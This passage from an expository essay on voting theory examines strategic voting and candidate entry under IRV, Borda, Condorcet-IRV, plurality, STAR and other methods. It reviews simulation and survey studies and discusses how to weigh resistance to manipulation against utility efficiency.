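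Other experiments have had mixed results. Dellis and Kröger cite one by Van der Straeten and colleagues, with groups of 21 or 63 voters, that also found that complexity hindered strategic voting under IRV. An older experiment by Herzberg and Wilson, on sequential votes over an agenda, found no such effect.

The 20% rate of sincere voting under IRV is probably far too low for public elections. Participants knew all the other ballots and faced only situations in which their own ballot could change the result, which encouraged them to look for a strategic vote. A voter in a large election has much less reason to look for one. In the British surveys, only 3.5% of the voters with nothing to gain from an insincere vote cast the best insincere vote available, though they voted under plurality, where it is easier than under IRV to see when a sincere vote is best.

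## What strategic voters and candidates do to the outcome

An opportunity to gain from an insincere vote counts against a method only if using it does harm, and it does not always do harm. In the 100-voter example, IRV elects A if everyone votes sincerely, but B wins if six of the CBA voters put B first. Sixty of the 100 voters prefer B to A, and with the candidates at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, the voters' total distance from the winner falls from 94.9 to 77.5. Condorcet-IRV elects B if everyone is sincere, but if 16 of the ABC voters bury B, A wins and the total rises from 77.5 to 94.9.

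A manipulability rate does not distinguish between these two cases. Unlike the majority for B over A, the comparison by total utility depends on the voters' assumed positions.

### The case against strategic voting

Strategic voters can elect a candidate they did not want. In the example, the Borda count elects B, and the ABC voters may hope to elect A instead by ranking B last. Each voter who does this takes a point from B and gives one to C. If 22 of them do it, C wins with 104 points to B's 103 and A's 93, although C is their last choice and the worst candidate by both majority support and total distance.

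*In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) responds to five arguments against strategic voting from Mark Satterthwaite's 1973 doctoral thesis. The first is that strategic voting gives voters who understand the method an advantage over those who don't. The second is that finding out how others will vote takes effort. The third is that people have a reason to conceal their preferences, so that others can't plan around them. The fourth is that politicians who vote strategically leave records that may mislead their constituents. The fifth is that the result comes to depend on voters' guesses about one another, as in the Borda case.

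Some evidence supports the first of these. Laiho's master's thesis reviewing the literature, *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform* (2026), cites Eggers and Vivyan's finding that richer and older voters are typically better placed to vote strategically.

Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, describes how strategy can also affect the party system. Under plurality, supporters of a third candidate often do better by voting for one of the two leaders, and the third candidate often does better by not running. He suggests that these incentives may explain much of Duverger's law, the tendency of countries that use plurality to have two dominant parties.

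### Dowding and van Hees's defence

Dowding and van Hees argue that strategic voting is not always insincere. In the 2000 American presidential election, some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore because Nader could not win and they preferred Gore to George W. Bush. Their votes were sincere in that they did want Gore to win.

They call this sincere manipulation. A group manipulates sincerely if it elects a candidate just by moving that candidate to the top of its ballots, and could not have elected anyone whom all its members like better. The six CBA voters who put B first under IRV meet this definition. The ABC voters who bury B under Condorcet-IRV do not, because A is already at the top of their ballots. They succeed by ranking C above B, even though they prefer B to C.

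Dowding and van Hees prove under what condition a group that can manipulate a voting method can always do so sincerely. A winner must never lose because some voters move her to the top of their ballots, even if they also rearrange the candidates below her. Plurality meets this condition, but IRV doesn't, because extra first-place votes can make its winner lose. The burying example shows that Condorcet-IRV doesn't meet it either. Someone who objects only to insincerity therefore has an argument for plurality. But under plurality, a Nader supporter who votes for Gore, even sincerely, cannot also show support for Nader on her ballot.

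They reply to Satterthwaite that the real problem is unequal information. To vote strategically, people have to learn how the method works and what their fellow citizens want, which a democracy should encourage. Nader's supporters had a useful second option that Bush's lacked, but everyone still had one vote. Voters can also gain by concealing their preferences when there are only two candidates. For example, Bush's supporters could have made Gore's victory look certain so that some of Gore's supporters stayed at home. Constituents mainly need to know how politicians vote, not what politicians privately prefer.

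Dowding and van Hees consider the dependence on guesswork perhaps the strongest of these objections, and they concede that manipulation may sometimes do great harm. Their answer about information is also incomplete because, as Laiho points out, people with more time and resources to learn keep their advantage. A method that usually makes a sincere ballot the best choice protects uninformed voters without requiring them to learn more.

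### When strategic voting raises total utility

A sincere ranking does not show how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another, but her decision to vote strategically can. Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, simulated this for the Borda count with three candidates and 201 voters, whose rankings came from impartial culture (IC). Each voter received a noisy estimate of the candidates' sincere Borda scores. She buried her second choice if

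(1 − 2|p − 1/2|) × (u₁ − u₂) − L > t.

Here p is the probability she assigns to her favourite outscoring her second choice, and u₁ and u₂ are her utilities for the two. L is the expected loss from helping her last choice win, and t is her reluctance to vote strategically. The first factor is largest when she expects a close race between her top two.

Suppose a voter values her favourite at 0.9 and her last choice at 0.1. She thinks her favourite has a 70% chance of outscoring her second choice and an 80% chance of outscoring her last choice, and that her second choice has a 70% chance of outscoring her last. Let t be 0.25, which Lehtinen considers the most plausible value. If she values her second choice at 0.3, the left side is about 0.32, so she buries her second choice. If she values it at 0.5, the left side is about 0.20, so she votes sincerely. A similar rule applies to compromising.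 Widely liked candidates therefore gain many strategic votes and lose few.

Strategic voting made Borda elect the candidate with the highest total utility more often under almost all of Lehtinen's assumptions. It did not when about 60% of voters voted strategically and how much voters liked their second choice depended little on which candidate it was. With t at 0.25, only 10 to 12% voted strategically.

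Compromising alone made the best candidate win more often under all the assumptions about utilities, while burying alone did so only when one candidate was generally a much better-liked second choice than another. The 100-voter example fits this pattern, since compromising improves the result there and burying worsens it.

Under Borda, most of the benefit remained when voters with one of the six rankings always voted sincerely. Lehtinen notes that under many other methods, total utility can fall if only some types of voters vote strategically. In the example, Condorcet-IRV elects A only because the CBA voters do not respond to the burying by ranking B first.

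These results depend on the model and on how success is measured. Strategic voting lowered Borda's Condorcet efficiency, so someone who judges winners by majority support would draw the opposite conclusion. IC also produces near-ties, in which a few strategic votes can change the winner. *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (Lehtinen, 2008) used similar methods with 2,001 voters and found that strategic voting significantly improved results under plurality, while approval voting did well whether or not voters were strategic.

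Other researchers are less optimistic about strategic voting. Laiho reports that Ianovski and colleagues compared 15 methods and found that a single strategic voter generally lowered welfare. But they measured welfare by sincere Borda scores, so they could not detect any benefit from strategic votes revealing how strongly people feel. Lu and colleagues, also using Borda scores, estimated an expected loss of 4% or less when a group manipulates the Borda count. Eggers and Nowacki, using survey data, found that strategic voting made results slightly better under plurality and slightly worse under IRV. IRV's resistance to strategic voting therefore has only a small benefit by this standard.

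In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen (2015) argues that strategic voting undermines the comparison of methods by axioms, because any axiom that only some methods satisfy can fail once voters are strategic. Condorcet-IRV always elects the Condorcet winner according to the ballots, but in the burying example it elects A even though a majority sincerely prefers B to each rival. Lehtinen would instead define the best candidate by total utility and count how often each method elects that candidate. His argument shows that no such axiom is guaranteed in practice, but not that strategic voters cause it to fail equally often under every method.

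### Voter satisfaction efficiency

Jameson Quinn's 2017 simulations compared voting methods under honest and strategic voting. His measure, voter satisfaction efficiency, is a version of social utility efficiency. Equal Vote, which campaigns for STAR voting, summarizes the results in *Election Accuracy*. In STAR voting, voters score the candidates, and the two with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff. A finalist wins the runoff if more voters scored that candidate above the other than the reverse.

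STAR's efficiency was above 98% with honest voters and above 91% when many voters were strategic. IRV's ranged from 80 to 91% and plurality's from 71 to 86%. Efficiency measures average utility, although Equal Vote describes the IRV and plurality ranges as how often each method elects the "correct winner".

Quinn also compared how often strategic voting helped the voters who tried it with how often it backfired. Under plurality, it helped 17 times for every time it backfired. The ratio was about 3 for range voting, 2.7 for IRV, 2.6 for a form of approval voting and 1 for STAR. A ratio near 1 means a voter with little information has no general reason to vote strategically.

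Quinn joined Equal Vote's board in 2020 and later refined the analysis with Sara Wolk and Marcus Ogren. An interest in a method does not make a simulation wrong, but the results depend on which strategies the programmer gives voters under each method. Researchers who were not promoting STAR also found that plurality performs poorly, but STAR's lead over the other reforms needs similar confirmation.

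### Candidates who enter or leave a race

Candidates can also act strategically. Green-Armytage simulated elections with 99 voters in a four-dimensional spatial model, where voters and candidates both preferred candidates whose positions were closer to their own. The table shows how often a group of voters could gain in a five-candidate race by using only compromising or only burying. The last two columns assume sincere voting. They show how often one of five candidates could get a winner she preferred by leaving the race, and how often one of three outsiders could do so by joining a two-candidate race and losing.

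| Method | Compromising | Burying | Leaving | Entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 59.4% | 0% | 25.1% | 0.3% |
| IRV | 6.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| Minimax | 0.8% | 28.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Borda | 30.8% | 54.9% | 1.3% | 3.8% |

In the 100-voter example, C has a reason to withdraw under plurality and IRV, because B would then beat A, and B is closer to C than A is. Under Borda, A's allies have a reason to enter the race. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, has the same positions as A, and every voter ranks D immediately below A. A then wins with 193 points to B's 185. D adds one point to A's lead over B on each of the 40 ABC ballots and doesn't change B's lead on the others, so B goes from 32 points ahead to 8 points behind.

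Under Condorcet methods such as minimax and Condorcet-IRV, no loser can change the result by leaving if there is a Condorcet winner, because the other head-to-head contests stay the same. A losing newcomer can't change the result either if there is still a Condorcet winner after she enters. IRV's advantage over plurality nearly disappears in crowded races. With 35 candidates, one of them could gain by leaving in 64% of elections under IRV and 65% under plurality, but in only 2% under minimax.

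The frequencies and efficiencies in earlier sections are for a fixed list of candidates, so they don't measure these effects. If C withdraws in the 100-voter example, plurality elects B and the ballots show no failure of the Condorcet criterion, but C's 35 supporters lose their candidate. Parties routinely make this trade-off when they hold a primary and nominate one person. Borda instead gives parties a reason to nominate several similar candidates, so its good results with a fixed list may not last once parties adapt.

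### Which voters candidates court

The voting method also affects which voters are worth courting. In an example from Ogren (2023), *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, candidate B can try to persuade either of two voters to rank B above A. One voter ranks the candidates ABC, and the other ranks them CAB and will not abandon C. Under plurality, B gains nothing by courting the CAB voter. Under IRV, the CAB voter can help B only if C is eliminated first, whereas the ABC voter could help from the first round. Under minimax, the two voters are equally valuable to B because each can add a vote for B over A.

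To measure this, Ogren sorts simulated voters by their opinion of a candidate and divides them into equal groups. He then makes one group like the candidate slightly more or less and checks whether the candidate's result changes. A score of 2 means a voter in that group is worth twice as much to the candidate as the average voter.

Candidates had reason to court more of the electorate under IRV than under plurality, but they still gained far more by appealing to their own base than to opposing voters. Condorcet methods and STAR gave the most balanced incentives. The differences between methods grew with more candidates and shrank when voters were strategic.

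Candidates can also change their platforms. *Politics Transformed*, a preliminary paper by Buisseret and Prato (2022), models two candidates, A and B, who divide a majority of the electorate, and a third, C, who has the largest core of supporters and a fixed platform. A and B each choose between pleasing their core supporters and pleasing moderates. Voters stay at home if they are unenthusiastic, and under IRV they leave candidates they don't like enough out of their rankings.

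Under plurality, A and B both have to beat C, so each appeals to the larger of two groups, their own core supporters or the moderates. Under IRV, second choices help against C, so A, the stronger of the two, may mainly need to finish ahead of B. Suppose A's core is 40% of the majority, B's is 10% and moderates are 50%. If 90% of core supporters vote but only half of the moderates do, A's core outnumbers B's core and the moderates combined, by 36 to 34. A can then stay ahead of B by keeping core supporters enthusiastic.

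Buisseret and Prato find that IRV can therefore make A less moderate than plurality does when A's core is much larger than B's, partisan loyalty is strong and many voters are disengaged. B always has more reason to moderate under IRV than under plurality. They contrast this with a model by Dellis, Gauthier-Belzile and Oak in which everyone votes and ranks all the candidates. In that model, IRV permits less polarization than plurality because a centrist who enters wins unless she gets the fewest first-choice votes.

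The record of countries that have used IRV is also mixed. Ogren cites research on Papua New Guinea, where local polarization became much stronger after the country switched from IRV to plurality in 1975, and electoral violence fell after it adopted a three-choice version of IRV in 2002. In Fiji, the result of the first IRV election led to a military coup. In the second, moderate parties won far fewer seats than their first-preference votes suggested, and they lost more votes to extremist parties through transfers than they gained from them.

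## Weighing the criteria against each other

Borda usually elects a candidate with high total utility, but groups of voters can often manipulate it. IRV is hard to manipulate but sometimes fails to elect the Condorcet winner. Choosing between them requires a way to combine the criteria.

The least controversial step is to discard dominated methods, which another method beats on one criterion and at least matches on the rest. The remaining methods form a frontier, where switching to a method that does better on one criterion always means doing worse on another. One way to choose among them is to give each criterion a weight and compare the weighted totals. Another is to require certain axioms and use the statistics to choose among the methods that satisfy them.

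### Weights for combinations of axioms

A weighted total can count the same success several times. Suppose that satisfying only one of two axioms in an election is worth 1, and satisfying both is worth 1.5. Method X satisfies both in 60% of elections and neither in the rest. Method Y satisfies exactly one axiom in every election, and each axiom half the time. The average election is worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 under X and 1 under Y. But if we multiply the value of each axiom, and of the pair, by the probability that the method satisfies it, and add the results, X gets 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.1 and Y gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

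*The probability of satisfying axioms* (Bardier, 2025) shows that this double counting can reverse the ranking of two methods. The remedy is to count the elections in which a method satisfies only a given set of axioms separately from those in which it satisfies more.

Bardier also lets a combination of axioms be worth more than the sum of their separate values. For example, strategy-proofness makes other axioms more valuable, because an axiom about voters' preferences guarantees little if the ballots misstate them. Similarly, high total utility is worth more in a method that resists manipulation, because if voters often have reason to vote insincerely, the method's results with sincere ballots are a poor guide to its results in use.

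### Scores for 54 methods

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2016), in *Statistical evaluation of voting rules*, scored 54 methods on resistance and efficiency. Resistance is the share of elections in which no group of voters can gain by voting insincerely. Efficiency is the share in which sincere voting elects the candidate with the highest total utility.

All the elections have three candidates. Most of the methods belong to four families, in which a first place earns one point and a second place earns between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1. Methods in the first family, which includes plurality, Borda and anti-plurality, elect the candidate with the most points. Those in the second eliminate the candidate with the fewest points and hold a majority vote between the other two, so IRV is the version in which a second place earns nothing. The other two families match the first two, except that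 they elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. The remaining methods include minimax, several that use ratings, and random dictator, which elects the first choice on one randomly drawn ballot.

Green-Armytage and colleagues drew their elections mainly from the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly survey in which Germans rate politicians. They used 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008, with a median of 1,012 respondents and 11 politicians per survey. They made one election from every set of three politicians in a survey, 126,637 in all, and used the ratings as utilities. These elections are far from independent, since a survey with 21 politicians produces 1,330 of them from the same respondents.

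| Method | Resistance | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 100% | 51.81% |
| Condorcet-IRV | 98.04% | 95.16% |
| IRV | 98.04% | 94.45% |
| Minimax | 84.61% | 95.19% |
| Plurality | 77.49% | 90.27% |
| Approval | 71.88% | 95.37% |
| Borda | 62.26% | 95.42% |
| Range | 18.14% | 100% |

Most methods have similar efficiency but very different resistance. Plurality does worse than IRV, Condorcet-IRV and minimax on both criteria. Starting from plurality, giving more points for second place raises efficiency but lowers resistance until the method becomes Borda. Borda does better on both criteria than anti-plurality and the scoring rules between them.

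### The frontier

Condorcet-IRV dominates IRV because it is equally resistant to strategy and 0.71 percentage points more efficient (about 900 elections). However, this advantage comes entirely from elections in which some group of voters could manipulate either method. If IRV does not elect a Condorcet winner, the majority who prefer her to the IRV winner could have elected her by voting strategically. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that, with three candidates, Condorcet-IRV is manipulable whenever IRV is, as both are in the 100-voter example. Condorcet-IRV's advantage therefore depends on how often voters use these opportunities to manipulate.

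Minimax is 0.03 points more efficient than Condorcet-IRV but 13.43 points less resistant. It elects the best candidate in about 40 more elections and is manipulable in about 17,000 more. Condorcet-anti-plurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places if there is no Condorcet winner, dominates minimax, scoring 86.06% on resistance and 95.24% on efficiency.

The table shows what we give up to gain efficiency when we move from Condorcet-IRV to other methods on the frontier. Normalized range rescales each voter's ratings so that her favourite gets 1 and her last choice gets 0.

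| Move to | Efficiency gained | Resistance lost | Loss per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet-anti-plurality | 0.08 | 11.98 | 150 |
| Approval | 0.21 | 26.16 | 125 |
| Normalized range | 0.34 | 27.75 | 82 |
| Range | 4.84 | 79.90 | 17 |

In the other direction, random dictator gains 1.96 points of resistance but loses 43.35 points of efficiency.

### How much weight resistance needs

If resistance has weight w and efficiency has weight 1 − w, Condorcet-IRV beats range voting when

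w × 79.90 > (1 − w) × 4.84,

which means that w must be above 5.7%. Random dictator overtakes Condorcet-IRV only when w is above 95.7%. No other method wins at any weight. Approval voting, for instance, costs 125 points of resistance for each point of efficiency, and anyone willing to pay that much would do better with range voting, which costs 17.

The first threshold can be read as the share q of opportunities for manipulation that groups exploit, if that share is the same under both methods. With honest ratings, range voting always elects the best candidate, so any successful manipulation elects a worse one. Suppose that every manipulation of Condorcet-IRV also replaces the best candidate with a worse one, which is the assumption least favourable to that method. Range voting then elects the best candidate in 100 − 81.86q percent of elections and Condorcet-IRV in 95.16 − 1.96q percent,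 so Condorcet-IRV does better if q is above about 6%. How often real groups succeed is unknown, and q could easily differ between methods.

The meaning of a weight depends on how the criteria are scaled. If we rescale both criteria so that the worst of the 54 methods scores 0 and the best scores 1, the weight that resistance needs for Condorcet-IRV to beat range voting rises from 5.7% to about 9%. Random dictator sets the bottom of the efficiency scale, although few people would propose it for a public election. If we leave it out, anti-plurality takes its place with 87.66%, and the threshold rises to about 28%. With a weight of 20% on resistance, removing random dictator from the list therefore changes the winner from Condorcet-IRV to range voting, so this way of choosing a voting method is itself vulnerable to a spoiler.

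One way to avoid weights is to count only the elections in which a method succeeds on both criteria. Condorcet-IRV fails on resistance in 1.96% of elections and on efficiency in 4.84%, so it succeeds on both in at least 93.2%. Minimax succeeds on both in at most 84.6%, its resistance score, and range voting in 18.1%. IRV ties with Condorcet-IRV because the two methods elect the same candidate whenever neither is manipulable. This standard strongly favors IRV and Condorcet-IRV over the other methods in the table, but it treats an election as a complete failure even when manipulation is merely possible.

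The right balance also depends on the setting. Green-Armytage and colleagues suggest that range voting might suit close friends choosing a restaurant, where everyone can be trusted to vote honestly, and that random dictator is a logical choice if avoiding strategic voting matters most.

### Axioms as fixed requirements

Requiring an axiom does not always make a method worse by other criteria. For example, adding a rule to elect the Condorcet winner makes a method satisfy the Condorcet criterion, and for most methods it cannot increase the number of elections that are manipulable. Limiting the choice to ranked ballots might not increase manipulability either. *Ordinality of a voting system and reduction of coalitional manipulability* proves that if voters' preferences are independent, then for any method that uses grades there is a ranked method that is manipulable no more often. But that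 ranked method may be less efficient than the graded one.

Condorcet-IRV violates monotonicity, just as IRV does. In the earlier example with six ABC voters, five CAB, four BCA and two BAC, there is a majority cycle, so Condorcet-IRV elects the IRV winner, A. If the two BAC voters move A to first place, the cycle remains and C wins. Among the ranked methods in the study that satisfy both monotonicity and the Condorcet criterion, Condorcet-anti-plurality is the most resistant. Requiring both axioms therefore lowers the best available resistance from 98% to 86%. Whether monotonicity is worth that loss depends on how often violations occur, and they are rare in real elections except in close three-way races.

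Holliday considers only methods that depend solely on head-to-head margins. One reason for this restriction is the principle that two voters with opposite rankings should cancel out. Condorcet-IRV violates this principle. If two ABC voters and two CBA voters join the same 17-voter election, every margin stays the same, but B now has the fewest first places, and C wins instead of A. Condorcet-anti-plurality also uses information that isn't in the margins, so the restriction excludes it too. Among the remaining methods, Minimax and Nanson's method have the highest resistance scores, at about 85%.

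Durand asks which methods are hardest to manipulate among those that satisfy axioms IRV violates. Ranked pairs and two similar methods are manipulable about as often as minimax. The rates differ by less than half a percentage point in both the American and the Netflix data when there are five or more candidates. Someone choosing among these four methods can therefore disregard manipulability and decide by other axioms or by simplicity.

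### Agreement between sources of elections

To test whether the results held beyond German politicians, Green-Armytage and colleagues repeated the calculations with 847 elections built from American surveys and with four random models: IC, IAC, and spatial models with one and eight dimensions. For each model, they simulated 30,000 elections with 99 voters.

The table shows how strongly the 54 methods' scores from the German survey correlate with their scores from other sources.

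| Other source | Resistance | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| American surveys | 0.990 | 0.946 |
| IAC | 0.979 | 0.862 |
| One-dimensional model | 0.810 | 0.589 |
| IC | 0.566 | 0.841 |

Resistance scores from the eight-dimensional model correlate strongly with those from the first two sources, at 0.977 for the American surveys and 0.988 for IAC. In all of these sources, IRV and Condorcet-IRV are the most resistant methods apart from random dictator.

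IC differs from the other sources because its near-ties let some group of voters manipulate most methods almost every time, so those methods all have resistance scores close to zero. IC agrees better with the other sources when there are 9 voters instead of 99, probably because margins are larger relative to a small electorate.

The one-dimensional model always produces a Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet method has the same efficiency. In this model, Condorcet-anti-plurality resists strategic voting better than IRV. No voter in the model ranks the middle candidate last, so it fits a vote on how much to spend on a project better than an election between politicians.

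The high correlations do not show that small differences in efficiency are reliable. Most methods score between 94% and 96% in the German data, so a few methods with much lower scores, especially random dictator, can account for much of the correlation. The large differences in resistance are better supported because they appear in surveys from two countries and in two quite different random models.

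### What the scores leave out

Range voting's perfect efficiency assumes that ratings are comparable between respondents and that voters would leave part of the scale unused. If voters all give their favourite the top grade and their last choice the bottom one, even if they do so sincerely, the method becomes normalized range. Its efficiency is 95.50% if the original ratings are still treated as the true utilities. Range voting's lead over Condorcet-IRV then falls from 4.84 points to 0.34, and a weight of only about 1.2% on resistance is enough for Condorcet-IRV to win.

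The efficiency scores also assume sincere votes. Strategic voting can improve results as well as worsen them, so a method with low resistance to it is less predictable than its efficiency score suggests, but not necessarily worse.

These problems arise only with three or more candidates. Green-Armytage and colleagues cite evidence that methods rank largely the same in resistance to manipulation when there are more than three candidates, and Durand's results for up to 11 candidates also favour IRV and its Condorcet versions. Other comparisons may change. In the Netflix data, minimax and plurality are about equally manipulable with three candidates, but plurality becomes the more manipulable of the two as candidates are added. The study also could not compare Condorcet methods that differ only with four or more candidates.

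Neither score measures whether voters can understand a method or will trust its results. Holliday thinks a club or professional association may accept a sophisticated method, but that simplicity is essential in political elections. Condorcet-IRV is easy to state, but officials have to publish head-to-head results and, if there is no Condorcet winner, the elimination rounds. For a city that now uses plurality, switching to IRV would bring most of the available improvement on both scores. Moving from IRV to Condorcet-IRV would change few results, so the case for it depends largely on how much a result like Burlington's harms public trust and on whether more moderate candidates would run if they could win.
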